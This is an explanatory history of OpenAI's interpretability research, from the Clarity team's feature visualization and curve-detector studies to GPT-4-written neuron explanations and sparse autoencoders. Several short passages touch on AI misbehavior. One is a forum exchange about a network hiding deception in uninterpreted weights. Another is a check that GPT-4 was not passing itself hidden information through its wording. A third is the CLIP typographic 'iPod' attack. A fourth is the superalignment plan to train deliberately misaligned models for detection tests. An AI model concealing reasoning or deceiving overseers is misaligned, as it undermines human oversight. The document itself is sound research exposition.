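# Interpretability research at OpenAI, from the Clarity team to the superalignment team and after

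## The Clarity team and the study of image models, 2018–2021

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. OpenAI has done it in two main phases. From about 2018, the Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, studied image models neuron by neuron. Later, researchers in alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) turned to language models. In 2023 they used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, and in 2024 they trained another network to break GPT-4's internal activity into readable pieces. Much of the vocabulary of this later work, and its hardest problem, came from the Clarity team's research.

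A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers $x$ from the layer before, multiplies them by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input. In an image model, the same neuron runs at every position in the picture, like a small detector sliding across the image. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting millions of them a little at a time until the network's outputs match a large set of examples.

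Nobody writes the rules a neural network learns, so people want to look inside it. A developer can measure how often a network labels photographs correctly without knowing what in the photographs determines the labels. It might be something the developer would reject. In Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that knowing how a system works helps people find the biases it has learned and intervene.

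A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out some computation.

### Making a picture of what a neuron detects

The Clarity team's main method, feature visualization, predated the team. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described it in *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal Distill, and Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) announced the article as Google's own work. In March 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan released a software library for the method and signed *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) from Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. Olah moved to OpenAI after that.

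Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization holds the weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise. The network computes the chosen neuron's activation $a(x)$ on that noise image $x$, and calculus gives the gradient, which tells how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the activation. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

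$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x\, a(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The trouble is that this recipe, used as it stands, produces garbage. The image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly and never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why. They suspected the steps at which the network shrinks its internal image, since these put checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

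So the method needs a constraint, or regularizer, to keep the image readable. A simple one is to demand that the image still work after someone nudges it:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\,a(T(x))\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is a small random shift, rotation or rescaling, drawn anew at each step, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over these transformations. A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel loses its effect when the image moves, while a feature such as a snout keeps its effect. For most of their pictures, the three researchers ran 2,560 steps, at each step shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, scaling it by up to 5 percent, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. They also had the algorithm adjust the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, scaled so that fine detail could not dominate. This produced better pictures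 sooner, though they could not tell whether it only sped up the optimization or also led it to a different result.

A strong constraint, such as a second network that has learned what photographs look like, produces near-photographic images but makes it unclear how much of them came from the neuron and how much from the second network. A single optimized image can also mislead by showing only one of the things a neuron responds to. One image in *Feature Visualization* suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several images to differ from each other, some had no eyes and showed mostly fur. The neuron also responded to similar textures in real photographs, including one of a spoon with the color and texture of a dog's coat.

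### Three claims about networks

Olah's conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) lists the Clarity team as Olah, Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. The team mainly studied InceptionV1, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) set out the research program and recorded who had done what. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights. Goh extended the work, and Cammarata then took it up and traced much larger circuits.

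*Zoom In* makes three claims that the team called "deliberately speculative". The team modeled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology, while the third was badly wrong. The team thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong.

The team first claimed that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest case is a single neuron. Many researchers doubted this claim in 2020. Some argued that image networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns, so an apparent dog-head detector might really be a fur detector. The team responded with examples, including neurons that detect curves and one that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Another family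 of neurons responds to fine detail on one side of a patch and a coarse, blurry pattern on the other, which helps detect an object's edge when the background is out of focus. That family may be the best evidence because the team had not expected it, whereas someone reading meaning into noise would presumably find what they were looking for.

In its work on circuits, the team claimed that researchers who know what the neurons in two adjacent layers detect can also interpret the weights between them. In InceptionV1, one set of neurons detects dog heads facing left and a mirrored set detects heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other over several layers, and then a later neuron takes input from both, so it responds to a head in either pose. The network could have relied on eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and the team was somewhat surprised that training had produced something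 so orderly. Olah also reported that deleting a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the circuit and saw the error they had predicted.

Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had by far the weakest support. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and the blurry-edge detectors in four well-known image networks, and in some networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They had not made the systematic comparison needed to settle the question, especially for circuits. If universality holds, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models; otherwise, they would have to pick a few important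 models and study each from scratch.

### The curve detectors

The most thorough case study concerns ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels in one preferred orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first checked whether the neurons behave this way. They expected this to take a week, but it took months.

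Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the team pushed it to produce something different. But an optimized image shows only what excites a neuron most. So Cammarata took one of the ten neurons and sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations. He divided them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and patches with no curve. The patches that excited the neuron most were reliably curves. Many of them were clocks, so to check whether the neuron was detecting clocks, the team traced which earlier neurons had driven the response. Those neurons had responded to the curve of the clock's rim.

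The evidence from weak activations is less clear. The neuron fires on about 11 percent of patches, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had labeled many of those as containing no curve. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the neuron's average output. The team attributed the rest to misfires and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Tracing the neuron's response did reveal such curves in many of the patches, but the 55 percent figure still leaves some room for doubt.

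Two further tests varied the images directly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one curve detector faded as the next in the family took over. When they drew artificial curves, some drawings drove a neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average. The drawings also exposed faults. Changes to a curve that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations, and the ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, which some neurons that respond to two orientations help to fill. (Gorton (2024), returning to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, a later tool, found additional curve detectors in those gaps.)

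How does the network build such a detector? The earliest layers detect edges. Later ones combine edges into lines, and lines into small, rough curve detectors. A neuron in 3b then adds up the activity of these simpler detectors over a five-by-five grid of positions. Before the cut-off at zero, its value at position $p$ is

$$h(p) = b + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} W_i(\delta)\; a_i(p+\delta)$$

where $i$ runs over the earlier detectors, $\delta$ over the 25 positions on the grid, and $W_i(\delta)$ is the weight given to detector $i$ at that position.

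The weights make sense when laid out as a picture. Take an early curve detector with the same orientation as the 3b neuron. Its 25 weights are strongly positive along an arc, in the shape of the very curve that the 3b neuron detects, and slightly negative or near zero elsewhere. The neuron is in effect checking, at each point where the curve ought to pass, for a smaller piece of curve running the right way. Early detectors with the opposite orientation get negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way counts against. For the next neuron in the family the whole pattern appears again, rotated. (These pictures simplify a little. They multiply two successive steps of the network together and leave out the cut-off at zero between them.)

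If this account is right, a person who understands it should be able to write the weights without training anything. Olah did this with a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the first edge detectors to the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then compared the handmade neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the two sets responded in roughly the same way. This is a demanding test because the circuit has about 50,000 weights. It shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the trained neurons may do more. The handmade version handles color and texture less well, and Olah and colleagues noted many smaller weights in the original whose role they did not understand.

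The larger doubt was about scale. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood roughly 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 or so neurons quite well, with about 80 percent coverage in the early layers. Language models were already far bigger. In an online discussion of *Zoom In*, one reader asked what would happen if researchers learned to explain 95 percent of a network's weights and the other 5 percent contained something dangerous, such as deception. One reply was that this would be unlikely unless the network was actively concealing something, and that researchers could use the 95 percent to train it away from deception before it got that far. Another commenter wasn't convinced, because a computation can be both important and hard to unravel without having been deliberately hidden. Evidence about curves could not resolve this disagreement.

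### Cats, cars and superposition

Some neurons were hard to interpret because they responded to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* had shown one, number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, that responded to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and calls such neurons polysemantic.

The neuron seems to respond to either cats or cars, rather than to a visual feature they share, such as eyes that look like headlights. The optimized images show a whole cat's head, whiskers included, and separately the shiny metal and corners of a car.

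Neurons with several meanings are a serious problem for anyone trying to read circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and researchers cannot consider them separately.

A second circuit suggested where polysemantic neurons come from. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in layer 4c, a neuron that combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature no longer has its own neuron. The weights spread it over a number of neurons that mostly detect other things, dogs in particular. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs in layer 4c, a failure to separate them does not explain the mixture.

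Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and proposed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. The geometry works like this. Give each feature $j$ a direction $v_j$ of length one, and let $s_j$ be how strongly the feature is present, so that the layer as a whole holds $\sum_j s_j v_j$. A later neuron can read feature $i$ by measuring how far the total points along $v_i$:

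$$v_i \cdot \sum_j s_j v_j \;=\; s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The last term is interference from the other features. With $n$ neurons, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular and so free of interference, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. As long as few features are present at once, the interference stays small and the network can use those extra directions. For example, dogs and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, so they can share neurons with little interference, although this makes the neurons harder for researchers to interpret.

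The geometry is sound, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it was thin in 2020. *Zoom In* says the network does this "presumably" to save neurons, and offers the car circuit as an illustration without measuring how well later layers recover the car feature. The team hoped either to "unfold" a network so that each unit had one meaning, or to train networks that never developed the problem, and OpenAI later tried versions of both. Researchers still dispute how common the problem is, and Cammarata argued in 2026 that most neurons have one main function.

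### CLIP and the departures

The team's last major paper from this period was *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021). It studied CLIP, a newer model that OpenAI announced in January 2021 and trained to match images from the internet with their captions. The researchers found neurons in the image half of CLIP that respond to an idea across very different kinds of picture. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer, they judged 76 percent interpretable, 18 percent polysemantic and 6 percent neither. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent.

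One polysemantic neuron responded, oddly, to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, perhaps because their spellings are similar. Superposition does not obviously predict this, and the paper suggests that such neurons may instead be left over from a stage of training when the network could not yet tell the words apart.

Because CLIP reads text in images, a written label can mislead it. When the researchers laid the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. The test made CLIP choose one label for a picture that contained both an animal and a word, so it doesn't show that CLIP failed to register the meerkat. Handwriting on a real object often misleads CLIP too, according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*. OpenAI also reported a limit to studying neurons one at a time. CLIP can often recognize that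 a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the team could not find a San Francisco neuron and suspected that some combination of neurons held the information. Microscope, a public catalog of neuron visualizations that OpenAI had released in April 2020, let outsiders examine the neurons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with several colleagues to help start Anthropic, a new company working on large models and their safety. The CLIP paper came out after Olah's departure, on March 4, 2021. Its author list gives no employer for Olah or Schubert, and places Shan Carter, who had co-written *Zoom In* at OpenAI a year earlier, at the software company Observable. It still lists Goh, Cammarata, Petrov and Chelsea Voss under OpenAI, and Axios described Goh that month as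 the company's lead researcher on Clarity.

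## Using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, 2023

The Clarity team needed months to check ten curve detectors. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons, and it was small for a language model by 2023 standards. OpenAI wanted a method that would work on networks too large for anyone to inspect by hand, with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (the weights and other numbers a network learns in training).

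The project also served a broader plan to have AI systems do alignment research themselves. Explaining neurons suited this plan because a program could check the explanations. If better models wrote better explanations, the method might keep pace with the networks it had to explain.

Nick Cammarata, from the Clarity team, had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders devised the method for scoring the explanations, and he and Jeff Wu led the project. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* on May 9, before OpenAI announced its superalignment team that July.

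### Explain, predict, compare

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token. In the first step, GPT-4 receives five excerpts, each 64 tokens long, on which the neuron was especially active. Each token comes with the neuron's activation, scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, with negative values counted as 0. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives these details in an appendix. GPT-4 then writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces an example in which GPT-4 wrote that a neuron in the fifth layer responded to citations, and a reference to the Testament of Moses did activate it.

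In the second step, GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. A program then compares the predictions $\hat a_t$ with the real activations $a_t$ over all the tokens $t$. The explanation score is the correlation between them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

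where a bar marks an average. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Predictions that are all twice too high lose nothing.

Suppose GPT-4 has explained a neuron as responding to colors. All the numbers here are invented:

| Token | she | wore | a | crimson | coat | a | green | hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
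| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The score is about 0.97 on the first five tokens alone, but it drops to 0.60 on all eight because the neuron doesn't respond to green, so "colors" was too broad. The score therefore depends heavily on the text the program uses. Most neurons rarely activate on random excerpts, so for the scores in their public dataset, the researchers mixed five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with five random ones.

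Correlation leaves open whether the neuron matters to GPT-2's output. The team's costlier measure, the ablation score, addresses this by running GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the predicted ones:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_{\hat a}(x),\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_{\mu}(x),\, m(x))\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is GPT-2's normal set of probabilities for the next token at each point in text $x$, $m_{\hat a}(x)$ is the same with the predicted activations in place, and $m_\mu(x)$ is the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over the tokens. The score is 1 if using the predicted activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. As Atkinson and Feucht recount in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team found correlation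 a reasonable stand-in for this score and mostly used correlation instead. The team also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case GPT-4 was passing information to itself in wording that people could not interpret.

### Mostly low scores

GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but most scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives the average score as 0.15. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI considered enough to account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Most of those neurons were not very interesting, and OpenAI found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had not explained well. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, first noticed that the explanations tended to be too broad.

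Scores fell in later layers. They also dropped sharply when the team explained larger models, and rose only slowly as the model writing the explanations became more capable. The last two trends are awkward for a plan that relied on the explainer keeping pace with the models it explained, although a better method could change either one.

Explanations written by people scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so GPT-4's lack of skill was only part of the problem. Some neurons, such as polysemantic ones, may have no short explanation.

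The researchers could raise the scores somewhat. They asked GPT-4 to propose possible counterexamples, ran these through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 revise its explanation using the resulting activations. They also trained new models with a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output), and the neurons of these models were easier to explain. Gabriel Goh, another former member of Clarity, suggested a version that makes activations sparser.

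The largest gain came from giving up on single neurons. Gao took up the Clarity team's idea that features are directions and looked for directions that were easy to explain. His procedure starts from a random direction $v$. GPT-4 explains it and predicts its activations $\hat a$ as it would for a neuron. The algorithm then holds those predictions fixed and adjusts the direction to fit them better:

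$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\, \nabla_v\, r(v \cdot x,\; \hat a)$$

where $x$ now stands for the activations of all the neurons in the layer and $\eta$ is again the size of the step. Then GPT-4 explains the new direction, and the cycle repeats. In layer 10, the directions reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison flatters the directions, since the procedure climbs the very score that judges them. Still, a gap this wide suggests that much of what GPT-2 represents in that layer is easier to describe along directions than neuron by neuron.

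### An audit of the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 explanations drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron fired for 64 percent of them, a precision of 0.64. The researchers then collected text on which the neuron did fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it. The explanations missed half of this text, a recall of 0.50. One neuron that GPT-4 had explained as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

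Huang and colleagues gave a simple account of how this can happen. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the predictions for them are right. Only a random excerpt that contains "2001" can expose the mistake. If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

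$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, the explanation's error goes undetected about 99.5 percent of the time, and the explanation can get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is false. The score for the invented color neuron likewise stays at 0.97 unless a green hat appears.

The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had linked a score of 0.8 only to a neuron's strongest activity. Some of the missing recall may come from weak activations, which were also the hardest to explain in the curve detectors. The strict threshold doesn't explain the precision errors, because a neuron that doesn't activate on "Thursday" wouldn't count as firing under a higher threshold either.

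Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons picked out by GPT-4's explanations affected the model's behavior. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, setting them to the values they take when the prompt mentions 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made swaps of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how closely the activations tracked the concept. Except for numbers, neurons chosen by the explanations had about as much influence as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more. The researchers found no task on which changing one neuron changed the model's behavior in the expected way.

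The failure with single neurons is weak evidence against any particular explanation, since a model can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, each with a small effect. The comparison between ways of choosing neurons is more damaging, because influential groups of neurons existed and the explanations did not help to find them.

OpenAI had conceded much of this in advance, warning that the explanations described correlations and might fail on unusual text, that a neuron might represent many concepts or one that people have no word for, and that the method ignored a neuron's effects. For instance, a neuron that fires on periods might signal that a capital letter comes next or help count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. The audit added error rates, which were high even for explanations near the top of the scale and for ordinary sentences. Huang and colleagues also objected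 to the use of natural language for explanations. More than 30 percent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it's hard to tell what "pizza and related food items" excludes.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another weakness in the score. It pools tokens from excerpts where the neuron is active and excerpts where it is quiet, so a predictor can do fairly well just by knowing which excerpts activate the neuron. OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data. GPT-4 had not seen the order of the excerpts, so the result does not suggest that it cheated. The explanations do contain information about their neurons. When Chen gave them to a newer commercial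 model, its predictions scored 0.197, compared with 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled among the neurons.

### Cheaper methods and stronger explainers

Asking a model for a number at every token is slow and expensive. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, replaced this step with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model reads an explanation and picks out the excerpts that fit it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. EleutherAI used these tests on the units of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity in many more units, each rarely active. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million units would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The combined results of the two tests correlated with the older scores at 0.61.

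In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) also found that showing the explainer only the strongest examples tends to produce explanations that are too narrow, so they included weaker ones. To test explanations of a unit's effects, which OpenAI's method had left out, they activated the unit artificially and checked whether the explanation fit the text that the model then wrote. One unit in Google's Gemma 2 made the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activated the unit had no simple description, so OpenAI's original method would probably have given it a poor score.

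In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, published *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for about 4.6 cents each. They trained one model to write descriptions and another to predict activations from them, then generated 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the best. On 100 neurons, their descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, although the expert could see the score and revise. OpenAI had found the opposite a year earlier. The trained predictor accounted for part of these high scores. With an ordinary model in its place, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but by 0.38 to 0.34. Choi and colleagues warned that a trained predictor might learn to reward wording that means little to people.

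By 2026, interpretability researchers routinely used automated explanation, mostly for sparse autoencoders. Other systems still followed the approach of OpenAI's and EleutherAI's, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. Neuronpedia, a public website for such explanations, includes some written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses these as the baseline for its own model, which was trained specifically for the task.

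Scoring has improved less. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 units and found that the most active token is usually in the exact center of the excerpt. A rule that answers yes whenever the center token is marked was right 98 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the models that read the explanations (both figures weight active and inactive excerpts equally). Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software and did not show that the shortcut changes which units are rated as better explained. Chen also cites earlier work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders scored well even on language models with random weights, so a good score is weak evidence that an explanation describes something the model learned.

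In 2023, OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses as a human researcher does. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron and refine an explanation of each by checking it against the activations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can independently do research with sparse autoencoders.

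## Sparse autoencoders and the end of the superalignment team, 2024

On July 5, 2023, two months after publishing the neuron explanations, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it and gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

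OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets out the team's plan. Alignment methods at the time relied on people to judge what a model did, and people can't reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore wanted to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align more capable systems. To check that the AI researcher was itself aligned, the team planned to automate the search for bad behavior and to use automated interpretability to find problems inside the model. It would then deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them.

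### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Neurons were a poor place to look for such problems. GPT-4 had failed to explain most of GPT-2's neurons, perhaps because superposition spreads features over many of them. Leo Gao's search for better directions had raised the explanation scores, but it worked on one direction at a time and needed GPT-4 in every round. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions at once, and researchers don't have to decide in advance what they should mean.

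OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) explains that any given text involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned, yet the activity inside the model is dense. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct that activity using only a few units at a time, so its units may come to match concepts.

Sparse autoencoders originated outside OpenAI. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding on natural images in 1996, and in 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the variant that OpenAI later adopted. In 2023, both Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and a team at Anthropic that included Chris Olah, applied sparse autoencoders to small language models, where they found units for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. In May 2024, Anthropic described a much larger autoencoder trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, with 34 million units, of which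 only 12 million were ever active.

### How the autoencoder works

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out to train very large autoencoders without wasting most of the units, which they call latents. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers from the language model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The autoencoder has two steps:

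$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input and measures how strongly the result matches each of $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually far larger than $d$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining latents (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each multiplied by its activation, to produce the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2$.

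Earlier autoencoders had no such cut-off. They set only negative values to zero and discouraged activity with a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

This has two drawbacks. The researcher cannot choose how many latents will be active, only adjust $\lambda$ and see how many are. The penalty also makes every activation too small. Suppose a latent's direction has length one and is perpendicular to the other active directions, and the input extends a distance $m$ along it. Setting $z = m$ would give the best reconstruction, but minimizing $(m - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = m - \lambda/2$.

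This invented example has three input numbers and five latents. The input, from a sentence about rising prices in France, is $x = (5,\ 3,\ 0.5)$. The offset is zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same directions.

| Latent | Direction | Match with $x$ | TopK, $k=2$ | L1 penalty, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising prices | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| France | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
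| Sarcasm | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −2.2 | 0 | 0 |

TopK reconstructs the input as $(5, 3, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.25. The penalty gives $(4.5, 2.5, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.75. Both methods remove the faint match with sarcasm, but the penalty also lowers each of the two latents that should be active by 0.5.

Gao and colleagues checked for this effect in real autoencoders by keeping the same latents active and solving for the activations that would best rebuild the input. These were higher on average than the encoder's own activations in the autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but not in the TopK autoencoders. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap between the two kinds of autoencoder, so TopK must also have had some other advantage. A drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents,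 however many concepts it involves. In the example, a passage about only cooking would still get a second latent.

Another problem was dead latents. A latent outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training does not adjust it, and it may never become active again. The team counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died.

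The first countermeasure was to start each latent with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction, as in the example. The second gave dead latents a job. At each step, the autoencoder leaves an error $e = x - \hat x$, and the dead latents that match the input best, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction $\hat e$ of that error. The training loss becomes

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat e\rVert_2^2$$

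with $\alpha$ usually $1/32$. Dead latents thus learn to supply what the living ones miss, for about 10 percent more computation. In the team's largest autoencoder, only 7 percent of latents were dead.

### Sixteen million latents

That autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. The team took the activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, where it expected to find many features not yet devoted to predicting the next token. It ran many of its comparisons on GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model.

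Error fell predictably as the autoencoders grew. For GPT-4 autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, the team fitted this formula:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With $k = 32$, the formula is roughly $1.5\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$. Ten times as many latents would cut the first term by almost a third, but the second would stay at 0.20. The researchers had not expected this floor, since an unlimited autoencoder can rebuild anything. They suspected that some of GPT-4's activity has too little structure to break down into features. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

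However, latents can be meaningless even when the reconstruction error is low. An enormous autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every possible input perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but this would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore used four other measures.

One measure was whether the autoencoder had found features that the researchers expected to exist. They assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a review is positive, and looked for the single latent that predicted each answer best. The latents predicted the answers better than individual numbers from the residual stream did, and in GPT-4 they improved during training even though nobody had trained them on these tasks. The test is limited to features that people thought to look for.

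Overly broad explanations could do well on the team's earlier score, so the team changed how it measured whether latents were easy to explain. Using GPT-4 to test whether explanations were too broad would have cost too much, so the team used a program that wrote explanations as short token patterns with blanks. These patterns predicted over 1.5 times as much of the real activity for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with slightly more false positives. The measure favors simple latents, however, because such patterns can't describe abstract features.

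For the third measure, the researchers switched off one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded the changes $v$ in the model's scores for all $V$ vocabulary tokens at $T$ positions. They then computed

$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert_1}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the changes and $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a latent changes a tenth of the scores equally and leaves the others alone, the result is 0.1. Latents came out at 10 to 14 percent and single numbers from the residual stream at 60 percent, so latents had more specific effects.

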